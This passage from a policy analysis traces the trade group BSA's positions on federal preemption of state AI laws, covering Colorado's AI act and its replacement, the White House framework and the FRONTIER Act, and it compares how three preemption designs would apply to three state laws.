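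BSA objected to the bill, but the loss of impact assessments was not its main complaint. In BSA's *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns* (2026), Albright said on May 4 that the bill would move the law "in the wrong direction" by broadening its scope, disrupting contracts and making developers liable for decisions outside their control. He did mention "robust assessments" as part of a better approach. Two days later, BSA's letter *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189* (2026) detailed its objections without using the phrase "impact assessment". BSA welcomed "notable improvements" in the bill, including the removal of duties to disclose information to the attorney general. It suggested that a duty of care (a duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm) would work better than the bill's liability rules, especially alongside a list of actions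 that satisfy it.

BSA lost when the bill passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026), and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. Holland & Knight (2026) told clients to review their AI contracts immediately, because the law voids clauses that shift the cost of a company's own discriminatory acts onto someone else. That supports BSA's warning about contracts. As enacted, the liability rules look milder than BSA feared. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that developer and deployer share liability according to fault, and that a developer is liable only if the customer used the system as intended.

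The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and replaces an act that Colorado "never implemented" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the attorney general, on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, to delay the duties in the state's new rules until at least twelve months after the final rules are published.

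### What the moratorium would have done to the original act

None of this had happened when Congress debated the moratorium in mid-2025. Colorado's 2024 act was still law, with all five features BSA had praised, but it had not yet taken effect.

The House text would have made the act unenforceable for ten years. The act regulated AI systems directly, and neither exception applied because its penalties were civil, not criminal, and its primary purpose was not to help companies deploy AI. Its impact assessments were also a substantive requirement with no federal equivalent. If Congress had already passed the federal law Espinel wanted, the assessments at least would have had one.

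The Senate versions would have let Colorado keep the act if it turned down broadband money. If the state took the money, the attorney general might have tried to use the final compromise's exception for laws on unfair or deceptive practices, because the act was part of the state's Consumer Protection Act. But he would have had difficulty showing, as the exception required, that the act's yearly assessments, which applied to AI and not to other software, put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

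The moratorium might have applied to some of the laws that Espinel cited as models. She told the Senate that impact assessments were practical because state privacy laws already required them. BSA noted that these laws cover certain types of profiling, and Steve Elkins expected the moratorium to block Minnesota's profiling rules.

If the act had been suspended, a Colorado employer using hiring software would still have had to obey federal anti-discrimination law, but no state or federal AI law would have required the employer or its supplier to assess the software.

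## What BSA proposed after the moratorium failed

On January 21, 2026, BSA proposed that federal law override state AI laws only on issues where Congress had written its own rule. In BSA's *Preemption With Precision* (2026), Craig Albright wrote that when Congress adopts a national approach to a specific AI issue, that approach "should preempt state laws addressing the same issue". The moratorium, by contrast, would have suspended state laws first and left Congress to decide later whether to replace them.

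### The case for precision

Albright argued that the principle would prevent a patchwork on any issue Congress took up, make bipartisan agreement easier, and let national policy develop "steadily and durably". He acknowledged that the preemption debate had "encountered some challenges", which understated the 99–1 vote against the moratorium. His point about bipartisan agreement is the most convincing, because outside budget reconciliation an AI law usually needs some Democratic votes in the Senate. A Democrat who wouldn't give up state laws for nothing might give up a few of them for a federal law on the same subject.

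He gave no figures for the cost of a patchwork, but CCIA, the trade group that had welcomed the moratorium, did. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by CCIA's chief economist that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. In the same analysis, CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, about 12 percent.

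Albright's example was the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in 2025, requires safety assessments, public safety documents and incident reports. New York had passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and was about to amend it to match California's law more closely. Albright suggested that Congress require developers of frontier models that pose certain risks to write a safety framework and disclose relevant information about it, much as the two states do. He added that these laws deal with threats, such as the spread of weapons of mass destruction, that are often best left to the federal government.

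The example is better evidence that Congress could agree on a law than that it urgently needs one. Congress could borrow rules that two large states had largely settled on. But New York was already rewriting its law to match California's, so the states were making their laws more consistent without Congress.

Albright also suggested that Congress could set voluntary disclosure standards and give companies that meet them a "safe harbor" from binding state transparency requirements. How much the public would lose depends on how demanding the standards are, which Albright did not specify.

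The states would keep an important role in protecting consumers, fighting fraud and improving workplace protections. These fields overlap with AI regulation, since software that ranks job applicants is a workplace matter and Colorado's original AI act was part of its Consumer Protection Act. Albright did not say whether states could still pass AI-specific laws in these fields after Congress acted, or only general ones.

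### The executive order and the White House framework

On December 11, 2025, six weeks before Albright's article, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast, it assigned a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also denied states with "onerous" laws any of their broadband money not meant for building networks. The order brought back something like the Senate's broadband condition without a vote in Congress.

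Albright responded the same day in a statement from BSA (2025). He welcomed the order's emphasis on a national approach and its instruction to the White House to prepare legislation, but did not mention the lawsuits or the broadband money. He said the best way to remove barriers to AI was legislation "grounded in areas of consensus". He may have been hinting that BSA preferred a law to litigation, though he criticized nothing in the order.

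House Republican leaders had just tried and failed to put preemption into the annual defense bill. It is unclear whether BSA supported them. BSA's website lists, among its AI filings, an October 16, 2025 letter on the final negotiations over the bill. But BSA had sent a letter at the same stage a year earlier, so sending one in 2025 isn't evidence that it took a side on preemption.

The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026, and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the framework would preserve some state authority over general laws, infrastructure siting and state governments' own use of AI. States could also keep general child-protection laws, including those that cover AI-generated sexual abuse material. *Decoding the 2026 White House AI Blueprint*, by the law firm Reed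 Smith, named Colorado's original act as a possible target.

The White House seems to have sorted state laws mainly by whether they were general or specific to AI, while BSA's principle depends on whether Congress has dealt with the issue. If Congress had no rule on a subject, an AI-specific state law on it could survive under BSA's principle but be preempted under the White House's approach.

Victoria Espinel did not mention this difference in BSA's *National AI Legislative Framework Sets Path for Action by Congress* (2026). She welcomed the framework and listed points of consensus, including fighting fraud, training workers and giving AI developers fair access to training data. BSA came closest to asking the White House for narrower preemption when she recommended "Preemption with Precision" as the best path to a lasting national law that allows "appropriate state-level flexibility".

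### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.

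This proposal was much more limited than the moratorium. Its ban was shorter, left out laws on how companies use AI, and came with federal duties. But it still seems to have overridden more state law than those duties replaced. For example, a state law that made developers disclose their training data would target development but have little to do with catastrophic risk. Under BSA's January principle, that law should survive unless Congress had written a rule on training data.

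Others objected to the draft's preemption clause. The consumer group Public Knowledge warned that it would stop states from passing even light rules on AI transparency and evaluation, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Lori Trahan's office. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but thought its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good.

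BSA did not join them. In a statement from BSA (2026), Albright called the draft "credible and substantive" and offered advice on its model definitions, thresholds, and auditing and reporting requirements. He did not mention the preemption clause, although his own principle gave him an obvious reason to object to it. BSA may have been happy with a broader clause than it had asked for, or it may have raised the matter privately.

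On July 23 the sponsors introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower clause on state law. According to Trahan's office, the bill overrode state law only on the catastrophic-risk issues it addressed. Public Knowledge then endorsed the bill. The new clause was closer to BSA's principle than the one in the draft Albright had praised. But the bill also requires independent audits, which BSA had opposed in California (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

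No BSA statement on the FRONTIER Act has turned up. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, does not quote BSA among the bill's supporters, but it does not quote CCIA either, and a group missing from such a list does not necessarily oppose the bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

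### What BSA asked the Senate for in July

On July 10, after the draft and before the bill, BSA sent Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell seven priorities for AI legislation. It wanted rules scaled to risk, duties that fit each company's role, and disclosures suited to their audience. It also asked for machine-readable records of where AI-generated content came from, narrow safety rules for frontier models, a national AI standard, and support for research and adoption.

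BSA's proposed national standard is broader than anything in Albright's January example. BSA wrote that an effective framework "should address both AI development and use" and should preempt "corresponding state obligations". The word "corresponding" keeps the January principle that a federal rule displaces only its state counterparts. But Albright had recommended that Congress act on whichever issues it could agree on, while a framework for all AI development and use would displace many state obligations.

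BSA's members had good reason to want the broader version. Most of them sell business software and don't train frontier models, so a law like Colorado's matters more to them than SB 53 does. The June draft would mostly have left such laws in place.

In the same letter, BSA backed a federal right for artists and other public figures to stop unauthorized use of their name, image, likeness or voice. If Congress created that right and overrode the corresponding state laws, it would presumably override Tennessee's law protecting musicians. Marsha Blackburn had resisted the moratorium partly to save that law, though she might accept an equally strong federal replacement.

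BSA did not mention impact assessments in the letter, though in 2023 it had asked Congress to require them. It kept roughly the same category of high-risk uses, describing AI that decides whether people are eligible for "important life opportunities" as riskier than AI used for tasks such as budget forecasting. It also wrote that regulators could request documents when they suspect a violation, but that companies should not have to submit sensitive information routinely.

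This looks like a change of priorities, but BSA has not renounced the idea. BSA (2026) introduced its 2026 agenda on January 20 as a program to promote the adoption of AI and business software. The two-paragraph introduction named no duties for companies, though one that short wouldn't list every request. In February, according to its list of filings, BSA took part in an industry letter on preserving the AI Risk Management Framework, the federal guide that Espinel had recommended. In May, Albright was still recommending assessments in BSA's statement on Colorado's replacement bill.

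BSA's July letter about priorities for legislation did not request impact assessments. One would expect such a letter to include any current request, so the omission is fairly strong evidence that BSA was no longer pressing Congress for them. It had continued to recommend impact assessments or something similar to states, but mostly as an alternative to provisions it liked less, such as outside audits in California and the new liability rules in Colorado.

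### Three designs applied to three state laws

The table below shows how the House moratorium, BSA's January principle and the June draft would each apply to SB 53, Colorado's original AI act and Washington State's law on election deepfakes. "Inferred" marks a reading of a proposal's wording that neither its supporters nor its critics had spelled out for that law. SB 53 was still a bill when Congress debated the moratorium, but the moratorium would have covered new laws as well as existing ones.

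| State law | House moratorium | January principle | June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Unenforceable for ten years (inferred) | Gives way if Congress passes a law on frontier safety | Unenforceable for three years (inferred) |
| Colorado's original AI act | Unenforceable for ten years (inferred) | Stays unless Congress passes a law on high-risk decisions (inferred) | Duties of deployers stay; duties of developers uncertain (inferred) |
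| Washington's election-deepfake law | Unenforceable for ten years | Stays unless Congress passes a law on election deepfakes (inferred) | Stays (inferred) |

The entry is uncertain because the draft uses the word "development". Colorado's original act required the company that built a loan system to document its risks, and a court might have treated that requirement as targeting development. But the act's requirements depended on a system's purpose, and they applied to AI systems, which are often products built on someone else's model. The bank's duties would almost certainly have survived, because a bank that buys loan software doesn't develop a model.

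The January column depends entirely on what Congress passes. If it passed only a frontier safety law, Colorado and Washington could keep their laws. The framework BSA described in July would also cover the use of AI, so it could override Colorado's act. Its effect on Washington's law is harder to predict, because a right to control one's likeness overlaps only partly with a rule against deceiving voters.

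### What counts as "the same issue"

BSA has not defined "the same issue", and the definition determines how much state law its principle would override. Suppose Congress required frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a state also required an outside audit. If the issue is frontier safety, the federal law would override the audit requirement, even though Congress had written no rule on audits. If the issue is the publication of safety frameworks, the state could keep its audit requirement.

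The phrase "corresponding state obligations" in BSA's July letter fits the narrower definition, since an audit doesn't obviously correspond to a duty to publish. But a developer facing different audit laws in several states would still complain of a patchwork, so BSA's main argument for preemption favors the broader definition.

Some statutes also cover several issues at once. SB 53 sets safety requirements and protects employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers. Albright would leave workplace protections to the states, so under his principle a federal safety law might override most of SB 53 but not its whistleblower protections. Congress would need to specify this, or a court would have to decide which provisions still apply.

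Exemptions raise a harder problem. In July, BSA asked for a high threshold, so that frontier rules would cover only models that pose material risks to national security. The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. If a state wrote safety rules for smaller models, a federal law that defined the issue broadly would override them, and the developers of those models would have no state or federal rules on frontier safety to follow. The moratorium would have created a larger gap of the same kind. The industry could fairly answer that Congress had exempted smaller models on purpose, and that the state was undoing its decision.

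The FRONTIER Act's sponsors dealt with part of this by listing the subjects. According to Broadband Breakfast, states could not place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office says states would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. The list leaves courts much less to interpret than "the same issue" does, and it settles the audit example in favor of federal law.

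Albright's principle doesn't settle when state laws should give way. It takes effect "when Congress acts", which could mean the day a federal law is enacted or the day companies have to comply with it. If a federal agency took two years to write the detailed rules, the earlier date would create a two-year moratorium on state laws on that issue. In comments collected by Trahan's office, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

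On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. This departs from BSA's principle, since Albright made no exception for stronger state laws. Companies would have a national minimum but would still have to follow stricter rules in the states that have them. Deciding which law is more protective would also be difficult if, say, a state required incident reports sooner than the federal law but for fewer kinds of incident. BSA does not appear to have commented on the change.
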